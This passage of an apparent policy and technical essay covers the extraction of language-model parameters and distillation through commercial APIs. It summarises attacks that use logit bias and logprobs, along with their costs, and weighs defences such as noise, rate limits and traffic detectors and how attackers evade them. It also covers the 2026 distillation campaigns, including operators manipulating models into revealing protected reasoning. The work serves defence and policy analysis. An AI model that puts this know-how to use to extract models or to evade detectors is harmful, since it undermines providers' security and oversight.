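Still, the bottleneck had been public for about six years before the two teams showed what it meant for commercial models, and both teams were researchers who wanted to publish. Nobody knows whether a thief would have been as quick. Carlini and colleagues also made their argument especially for attacks that are easy to identify. Recovering the weights of a gated block is much harder, so a paper on it may save attackers more time.

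Publication helps defenders, but the benefit is easy to overstate, because a provider warned privately can change its API without a published paper. Publication most helps providers that nobody warned and engineers who will design later APIs. It also lets outside researchers judge whether a fix is good enough.

The benefit is smaller for theoretical papers. A provider that reads the paper by Bhattamishra and colleagues learns to be careful about letting outsiders feed vectors into an attention head, but it could act on that warning without seeing the algorithm. The full proof matters mainly to other researchers, who need it to check the result and find where it stops holding.

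APIs are relatively easy to patch, which strengthens the case for delaying publication by the weeks or months a patch takes. The provider runs the software on its own servers, so a single change protects the model from every customer at once. A patch can't undo an extraction that has already happened, however, and it may remove features that people use, including the ones Finlayson and colleagues relied on for their audits.

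Cryptography is harder to repair, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a different choice. On 5 December they announced that they had restricted access to weaknesses their researchers had separately found and would not publish their methods. The affected cryptography has to be replaced across the internet, and the two companies expect to finish with their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The most important consideration in deciding whether to publish a result is how close it is to a working tool. Before OpenAI changed its API, anyone with an account could have repeated the attack by Carlini and colleagues, whereas Liu's algorithm hasn't been tested even on toy networks. Treating the two alike because both papers mention model stealing would either withhold harmless mathematics or leave a live system open to attack.

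However, an author's assurance that a result has no immediate implications is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and later work can remove those assumptions. Bhattamishra and colleagues left the learning of multi-head attention to future work, and other researchers solved it the same year. The assumption that an attacker can send vectors has lasted longer, partly because providers control that access. If a method recovered the hidden layers of a commercial model without that access, it would be the clearest case for following Carlini and colleagues and warning providers before publishing.

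## Hardening APIs against parameter extraction

The only published extraction of weights from a commercial language model depended on logit bias, an optional API feature. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered this feature. Providers can therefore block the known attack by changing their APIs, but every change takes something away from customers.

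### Restricting logit bias

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias altogether. Customers then see scores only for the tokens the model ranks highest, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs from such an API. But developers use logit bias to keep a model to a fixed set of answers, suppress unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning, so Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing it could make an API much less useful.

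A block-list would preserve one of these uses, since customers could still name tokens that the model must never produce. They could no longer raise a chosen token's score by a known amount. Carlini and colleagues judged that a block-list would prevent their attack.

Google and OpenAI chose a milder measure, limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs in the same request. Carlini and colleagues had warned both companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that returned scores for the prompt's own tokens.

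The 2024 changes made the attack more expensive, but not enough to stop a company that really wanted the result. Carlini and colleagues put the increase at about tenfold, which would have raised the cost of extracting babbage's output layer from $12 to about $120. Finlayson and colleagues assumed a less efficient method and estimated that the cost of finding the subspace for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would rise from $512 to $16,384.

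### Hiding the scores

A provider could also stop returning scores, but the tokens a model outputs still depend on them. If a token has a probability of 0.24, the model will output it about 24 times in 100 repetitions of the same request, so a customer can estimate the probability by counting. But measuring a probability of 0.01 to within 1% this way takes about a million repetitions, and extracting an output layer takes thousands of precise scores for each of thousands of prompts.

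Logit bias makes hidden scores much easier to measure, because a customer can add a known amount to one token's score and see whether it overtakes another. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind recovered scores to about 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per score. When the API also returned the top five logprobs, they obtained 23 bits with a quarter of a query per score. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's output layer, up to an invertible matrix, from an API that accepted biases and returned only tokens.

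Hiding scores is therefore a weak defence if the API still offers logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings that control token choice could also leak scores, and doubt that providers can hide this information completely in the long run.

The attacks that recover hidden-layer weights from labels alone don't transfer to language models, because they need to change an input by tiny amounts, which tokens don't allow. They therefore don't show that a chatbot's text is enough to extract its weights. Logit bias can be changed in small steps, but it acts after the last layer, so it can help reveal the scores and the output layer but gives no control over the vectors that enter the hidden layers.

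A provider can return fewer or less precise scores without withholding them entirely. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's logprob and lets customers either lower a token's score by 1 or leave it alone. They believed this was much stricter than any provider would choose, but they could estimate each score to about 6 bits with one query. These estimates are far less precise than those from their main method, so an attacker might have to repeat many queries.

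Rounding the scores has a similar effect to adding a little noise, which doesn't mask a model's hidden dimension. The attack finds the dimension from a sharp drop in the singular values of the collected outputs. By Weyl's inequality, if the largest singular value of the error matrix is 10, the errors can't move any singular value of the outputs by more than 10. If the smallest genuine value is 50, the genuine values stay at 40 or above and the spurious ones stay at 10 or below, so the drop is still easy to see.

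### Adding noise

Stronger noise can hide the drop, but if the API adds new noise to every answer, an attacker can average the noise away. Averaging 16 answers to the same request reduces the noise to a quarter of its size. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Elette Boyle and colleagues, July 2026) reports that new noise stopped protecting the hidden dimension of Mistral-7B, an open model, after about 40 repetitions.

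One defense adds noise to the model's outputs using an idea from watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly raising the scores of a secret selection of tokens. The defense calculates the noise from the model's final hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. The noise for different prompts looks unrelated.

Several simpler schemes failed. Adding the same noise to every output shifts the whole subspace without disguising its dimension. Multiplying each output by a random number also fails, because any multiple of (2, 3, 5, −1) stays in the same plane through the origin. The team also tried sorting the noise to match the order of the logits, so that the ranking of tokens would not change. Most surprisingly, the sorted noise alone revealed the dimension of 4,096.

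The better schemes add noise to the scores, either directly or after applying the softplus function. Softplus replaces x with ln(1 + eˣ), which barely changes large scores and compresses low ones towards zero, while keeping the tokens in the same order. For example, it turns 5 into 5.01 and −5 into 0.01. Boyle and colleagues measured the effect on Mistral-7B's answers with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model (lower is better).

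| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Top 50 tokens unchanged | Withstood the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 100% | No |
| Add 1 to a quarter of tokens | 54.6% | 3.73 | 81% | Yes |
| Add 2 to half of tokens | 49.3% | 4.49 | 66% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 85% | Yes |
| Softplus, then add 1 to a quarter of tokens | 56.7% | 3.35 | 92% | No |
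| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.6% | 3.37 | 94% | Yes |

Softplus with Gaussian noise lowered the MMLU score by only about one point. But it moved about half of the total probability to different tokens on average, compared with 14% for Gaussian noise alone. Customers who wanted only text would hardly notice, but the logprobs would be of little use.

The protection is also less certain than it looks in the last column. The scheme in the fifth row failed only because the team designed an attack for it. In one test, that attack put the dimension at roughly 3,600. Nobody has proved that the scheme in the last row would survive a better attack, and Boyle and colleagues leave that question open.

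In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) examined noise as a defence against distillation, not weight recovery. The provider chooses how much accuracy suspicious accounts should keep, and a formula gives the amount of noise to add to the scores it returns to them. Across eight language models, the resulting accuracy was within 1.4% of the target on average.

Only heavy noise was very effective. Without noise, the main target, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, had an accuracy of 72.0% on MMLU, and three smaller models gained between 3.1 and 7.0 points by training on its output scores. When noise reduced the target's accuracy to 68.2%, the smaller models still gained between 2.7 and 4.8 points. When it reduced the accuracy to 53.1%, two of them gained nothing and the third gained 2.3 points. Few paying customers would accept that loss, so the defence depends on identifying the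 accounts that are trying to copy the model and adding noise only to their outputs.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many queries an attacker needs to average out the noise, using an image classifier. A copy trained on noisy scores reached 50.0% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a copy trained on clean ones. Averaging 16 queries per image raised the noisy copy's accuracy to 60.4%. When the noise depended only on the image, 16 queries raised it only to 50.3%. They prove that no way of combining repeated answers about a single input can guarantee a better result than averaging them, but the proof does not limit what an attacker can learn from many different inputs.

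Testing against a single fixed attack can make noise look more effective than it is. Rounding and noise both hindered Hasan and Vassilev's curvature attack until they adapted it, after which the average alignment under noise returned to 0.91. Their attack doesn't work through an ordinary API, so this result doesn't measure how well noise would protect one, but it is a good reason to distrust any defence that its designers have not tried to break.

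### Changing the output layer

Noise and API restrictions don't remove the weakness that makes extraction possible, the softmax bottleneck. A provider could remove it by replacing the output layer with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. Carlini and colleagues point out that this is inefficient, because the size of the second matrix grows with the square of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have about 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B.

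Finlayson and colleagues suggest architectures that avoid the bottleneck, such as existing models that read and write bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the hidden dimension of any large model, so the outputs can fill the whole space. This would fully prevent the attack and might also fix some problems that large vocabularies cause, such as a model's poor knowledge of spelling. But it is the most expensive defence, because the provider would have to train a new model.

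An easier option is to disguise the hidden dimension after training. The provider adds extra columns to the output layer and feeds them random numbers, keeping their effect small enough that the model's answers don't noticeably change. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, look as if it had 1,024. The method doesn't restrict the API, but the added randomness makes the scores slightly less exact.

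### Rate limits and traffic monitoring

To measure a model's hidden dimension, an attacker needs at least as many token scores for each prompt as the model has hidden dimensions, because scores for 4,000 tokens span at most 4,000 dimensions, however wide the model is. A provider could therefore limit how many logit-bias requests it accepts for each prompt. If each request reveals five scores, a limit of 819 requests allows 4,095 scores, one too few to reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096.

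Carlini and colleagues see serious drawbacks in such a limit. If the provider set it to suit its model, the limit would reveal the model's dimension. The provider would also have to record every customer's requests and combine the records across accounts, since one person can open many. The combined record would create privacy risks.

Traffic monitoring looks for suspicious patterns without setting a fixed limit. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) tests a method that examines queries in batches of 1,500. A language model converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning, and a statistical test measures how much the batch differs from ordinary past traffic. The detector, which needs no examples of attacks, raises an alarm if that difference is larger than 95% of the differences between ordinary batches.

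The detector's false-alarm rate was 0.3%, which would mean about two false alarms a day for a service that receives a million queries a day, or 667 batches. It caught every batch in which at least 25% of the queries were attack queries, 93.7% of batches with 10%, and 59.0% of batches with 5%. Another method caught 70.5% of the batches with 5%, but its false-alarm rate of 14.2% would mean about 95 false alarms a day for the same service.

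In the one case the team examined, when the attacker chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic, detection of the most diluted batches fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the attacker's copy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The record of past traffic is a bigger weakness. When 5% of the supposedly ordinary queries in that record came from attackers, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%. A provider that has already missed a slow attack might therefore end up with a useless detector.

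All the attacks in the study were forms of distillation. Extracting an output layer produces a different pattern of queries. Even babbage's output layer took up to 40 million queries to extract, most of which would have used logit bias. This pattern should be easier to notice, but the detector examines only the text of queries, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on such an attack.

Monitoring individual accounts is less reliable because an attacker can spread queries over many of them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against distillation that makes answers to similar questions from different accounts overlap, without changing the quality of any one customer's answers. The defence makes text less useful for training a copy but does not hide scores.

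### Which APIs still return logprobs

Researchers disagree about how many providers still return logprobs. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that did so, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?*, the 2026 paper from Apple, says many frontier APIs expose the top 20 scores, and names Gemini and several OpenAI models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training data, also gives 20 as the usual maximum.

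The main disagreement is over whether Google's API returned logprobs, and the evidence supports the later papers. Zhang and colleagues identified the number format of Gemini 2.0 from its logprobs, so the API must have returned them at the time. The 2025 statement was either too narrow or true only for a while.

OpenAI and Google have therefore probably both offered the top 20 logprobs for some models. It is less clear whether they do so for their newest models, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 are no longer current. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026), a paper on checking the work of commercial APIs, lists token counts, response times and error messages among the things that APIs like OpenAI's and Anthropic's return, but not logprobs. This is only weak evidence that logprobs are unavailable, because they are usually an optional extra.

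An API that returns 20 logprobs now reveals much less about the output layer than one that returned five before the 2024 changes, because major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on.

### What customers and auditors would lose

Removing logprobs as well would protect models further, but it would also make them harder to check. Logprobs are the most direct way to check whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Researchers also use them to infer what fine-tuning has changed, and evaluators use them to estimate dangerous capabilities more precisely. Customers can send the same prompts every week and watch for changes in the logprobs, which can reveal an update before it visibly changes the text.

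The more powerful audits need complete outputs. Finlayson and colleagues used a model's subspace to detect replacement or retraining, and also proposed a test for LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. If a provider applied LoRA to the output layer, the new outputs would fit the old matrix plus a small correction of this kind. They left the algorithm for finding that correction to future work.

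These audits rely on the same regularity as the extraction attack, so some defences would block both. Boyle's noise hides the hidden dimension by pushing outputs out of the subspace, which would also stop customers from using the subspace to identify the model. A provider that adopted it would protect a fact of limited value to competitors but lose a way to prove to customers that it had not switched models.

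In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues proposed a way to verify outputs without letting everyone identify the model. It uses the high-dimensional ellipse on which a model's logits lie. Outsiders can't feasibly calculate this ellipse for a large model, but a law might require providers to share theirs with a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's logprobs lay on the provider's ellipse.

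To run this check, the customer would need complete logprobs, which providers don't normally return. The check also covers only one token at a time, so someone could assemble a false answer from genuine outputs to different prompts. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep a record of every output, which would be expensive, or that the third party could use a model that reconstructs prompts from logprobs to test whether each output fits the text before it. A provider could also avoid the check by altering its outputs slightly, which would move them off the ellipse.

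Cryptographic proofs could replace some of these audits without exposing any scores. Finlayson and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves a particular model produced an output while keeping the model secret, but running a model this way requires much more computation. *FlashProve-Next* aims to make such checks practical for commercial APIs. It would reveal only what the API already returns and some public facts, including when the provider updates the model and which version period each request belongs to. Customers could then detect an unannounced change without receiving logprobs, but they would still need the scores to check calibration or study what the model has learned.

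For most customers, it is better to restrict logit bias than logprobs. The known attacks on the output layer depend on logit bias, and a short list of logprobs is enough to check calibration on multiple-choice questions and detect many model updates. Audits that need complete outputs are harder to support, because anyone who collects enough of these outputs can recover the output layer up to an invertible matrix. A provider could offer complete outputs to a few vetted auditors under contract, so that it knows who holds the data.

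## What weight-security policy covers

A provider that gives complete outputs only to vetted auditors treats those outputs as sensitive because they reveal part of the weights. Weight-security policy usually starts from the more familiar danger that someone will copy the file that stores the weights and run the model elsewhere. Whether a policy also covers an outsider who only sends permitted queries depends on how its writers define what they are protecting.

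### RAND's security levels

Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise, and a thief who steals the weights can skip all of that. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, the thief then needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model.

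RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from guessed passwords and bribery to an armed break-in. Only two rely on collecting the model's answers. RAND calls these model extraction, which infers the weights from the answers, and model distillation, which trains a new model on the answers.

Model extraction and distillation both fall within RAND's stated scope, the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. However, RAND also excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, which is how a customer would extract or distil a model. Most of its detailed advice concerns the developer's own computers, buildings and staff.

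The experts' views on how hard extraction is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, and most agreed that the uncertainty was large. RAND's examples include the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues and an older attack on the algorithm that mobile phones used to identify themselves to the network. The algorithm's designers had tried to ensure that nobody could work out a phone's secret key by running the algorithm repeatedly, but attackers did. Nobody designed neural networks to resist this kind of attack. But a phone's key is tiny compared with a language model's weights, and RAND accepts that the size of the weights could be an obstacle.

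The 2024 attack recovered real weights, but nobody has published a way to extract a commercial language model's hidden-layer weights through text queries.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect queries |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | A secret text placed before each prompt; training on known attacks |
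| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A limit on queries per credential; blocking of suspicious queries |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Checks on outputs, and changes to them before release |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same response time for every query |

The levels are a guide for security teams and have no legal force. In 2024 RAND thought no developer could yet reach SL5. It also warned that AI-specific measures, including most of those in the last column, were less reliable than the rest. The SL5 measure now has some research support, since Ellis and colleagues used response times to estimate the size of open models.

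RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. On that basis, its first limit on queries is set at too high a level. Extracting the output layers of ada and babbage took expertise, but otherwise only an ordinary account and $16. A company could have met SL2 in full and still exposed its output layer.

The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. It works best against someone copying the file. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte file would take almost three years. But the scores that determine LLaMA 65B's output layer, about 262 million numbers, take up only about a gigabyte, and they are sent out as answers to a customer.

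RAND states that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Guards and encryption therefore do not stop an API from leaking model parameters.

### Exact, partial and functional copies

A policy that mentions "model extraction" may not cover weight recovery, because people use the term for different things. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a page in a guide to AI security, defines it as duplicating a model's functionality by training a copy on its answers, which RAND's 2024 report called distillation. The guide rates such attacks as low to moderate in difficulty and high in consequence, which is reasonable for distillation. Anyone who applied that rating to weight recovery would badly overestimate how easy it is. The legal and security publication Lawfare also uses "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as synonyms.

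The narrowest rule would protect only the developer's exact weights. It would miss even a perfect extraction, because symmetries allow different weights to compute the same function. Any rule meant to cover extraction therefore has to include weights equivalent to the originals.

RAND does this by counting a "functional equivalent" of the weights, but that phrase can be read broadly. Distilled models fall well short of strict functional equivalence, which requires agreement on every input. In a memo of 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese firms of distilling American models. He wrote that the copies are cheaper but do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

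A weight-security rule that covered every model trained on another model's answers would include a great deal of ordinary AI research. Limiting the rule to strict equivalents of the original model would exclude every distillation campaign that companies and governments have complained about.

Partial recovery is harder to classify. RAND left open whether a fraction of the weights would be of any use to an attacker. When its experts scored the feasibility of an attack, they counted a step as a success if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even if it did not complete the theft. The 2024 extraction probably fails that test because it offers no obvious way to recover the preceding layer, but it would pass if someone found one.

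A threshold set as a percentage of the weights would produce odd results, though it would be simpler. With a threshold of 1%, extracting the output layer of LLaMA 7B would count as theft but extracting that of LLaMA 65B would not, because the layer is a smaller share of the larger and more valuable model. A percentage also doesn't account for which weights are taken. In the attacks on ReLU networks, the first layer is worth more than its size suggests, because the attacker needs it to extract the others.

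The hidden dimension is part of a model's architecture, not one of its weights. RAND's 2024 report left architecture out, partly because so many employees need to know it and it is small enough to memorize. RAND has since published a companion framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which covers techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It has 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own, and RAND describes it as a tool for organizations that have already decided what to protect. A hidden dimension alone would probably not qualify as such an insight, because it is of so little use to a competitor.

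### The distillation campaigns of 2026

While researchers were extracting weights from small networks and isolated blocks, companies and governments became much more worried about distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to train their own models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained about a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and called it intellectual property theft.

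Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to two US senators, which Reuters saw. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carries the Reuters story and gives these figures, all of them Anthropic's:

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
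| Operators linked to Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, no more than a busy legitimate customer might make. The limit on queries per credential that RAND recommends at SL3 would hardly have slowed the campaign.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

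The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Query counts cannot establish that, because they do not measure how much the answers improved a model.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in readable form. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

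The evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses, account data and infrastructure in the February cases, and that other companies had confirmed some of its findings. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. It told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

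In these accounts, the companies and agencies describe the loss of answers, reasoning and capabilities, but none reports that anyone recovered weights. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to get grades for training another model. OpenAI says the July operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

News reports can blur this. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. But the passage of the April memo that the security association ASIS quotes describes proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions.

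The number of queries does not show which kind of attack is under way, because the total in the Alibaba case is not far from the 40 million queries that extracting babbage's output layer could take.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' charges on 9 September and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That description is hard to dispute, and the agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in their advisory. But it does not answer the American complaint, which is about permission. The agencies object to false accounts, resold access and violations of terms of use, and OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as systematic and *unauthorized* use of a model's outputs.

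### The official response

US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In its letter, Anthropic asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about attacks, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026).

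*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) goes further than some other proposals. It supports a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and placing Chinese laboratories implicated in distillation on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Hansen argues that keeping new technology from foreign companies would give American ones more time to develop their models safely. The bill's title equates distillation with stealing a model, and rules about weights most need to avoid that confusion.

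Sanctions also carry diplomatic risks. By June the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would frighten China's AI labs.

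The government can also restrict access to a model even when its weights don't move. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic then disabled access to the models worldwide, a far less targeted measure than limiting logprobs.

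### Weight security, API abuse or trade secrets

Policymakers could treat leakage through queries as a matter of weight security. The argument for this is that a working set of weights is equally dangerous however a thief obtained it, and the developer can't take it back. This policy would also give the security team a say in what the API returns. If that team had been responsible for the weights, it might have asked what customers could calculate with logit bias.

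Rules for weight access do not suit a public service. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens. If every query counted as access, a company under that limit could not sell queries to the public. A broad definition could also force companies to report harmless leaks, such as a model's hidden dimension, alongside thefts that endanger the public.

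Treating leakage as API abuse suits distillation better. A provider can enforce its terms of use without waiting for a court, and OpenAI stopped the July campaign within four days of the surge. But Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it had banned within hours, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to Just Security. A company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as a harder problem than direct attacks. The buyer may never send the provider a query. And because the provider writes the terms, it can forbid research it finds embarrassing, including a customer checking whether it has secretly changed models.

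Trade-secret law offers compensation and a threat of punishment, which account bans do not. It generally bars people from improperly acquiring information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. Weights fit that description well, and so does reasoning that a company withholds. A model's ordinary answers fit it badly, since the company sells them to anyone who pays. The law also tends to allow people to work out how a product functions by examining it, so a case might depend more on the false accounts or the broken contract than on the calculation. A court would want better evidence than OpenAI has published about Moonshot, and a judgment against a company in China could be hard to enforce.

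The most sensible way to classify an incident is by what the outsider obtains. If someone uses queries to recover weights that reproduce a working part of a model, or that make it feasible to recover the rest, the developer should treat the incident as weight theft, even if every query was permitted. If someone collects answers to train another model, that is API abuse, however many answers they collect. This would reserve the strictest rules for the rarest and most serious incidents. But a provider often can't see what a customer has calculated, so it would have to judge from the kind of queries it received.

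### Auditors under the same rules

Outside auditors can look much like distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large business. An evaluator running thousands of test questions on a new model would trigger both warnings.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a company mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would unknowingly test a degraded model and might underestimate a dangerous capability. If companies shared intelligence, as the agencies recommend, others could repeat the mistake. Providers could avoid this by registering evaluators' accounts and promising them unaltered answers, but that would rule out surprise audits.

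Hidden reasoning presents the same conflict. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented distillation as a safety problem and described OpenAI's defences against it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal attacks recovered protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries of it, so the secrecy protects something valuable.

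O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to follow what an autonomous system is doing. The reasoning isn't completely reliable, but it often gives the first sign that a system has stopped following instructions. The objection is strongest for customers who let a model take actions that are hard to reverse. Showing them the reasoning under a contract would limit the leak to people the provider can identify, as it would for complete outputs.

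Access to internal values needs more care, because measures against file theft can block it. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. At two bytes per number, saving every layer's hidden state for 100,000 tokens of text produces about 131 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's weights. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop a thief from copying the weights would also stop an auditor from exporting those hidden states.

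RAND's benchmark for SL3 suggests a way round this. Authorized people work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and the developer controls and monitors their sessions. This resembles the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues recommend for audits. The auditor's programs would run on the developer's computers, and only the results would leave. The developer would still have to check those results, since exact inputs and outputs from a single step can reveal that step's matrix. But a probe's accuracy or a list of active features contains far less data than the hidden states used to compute it.
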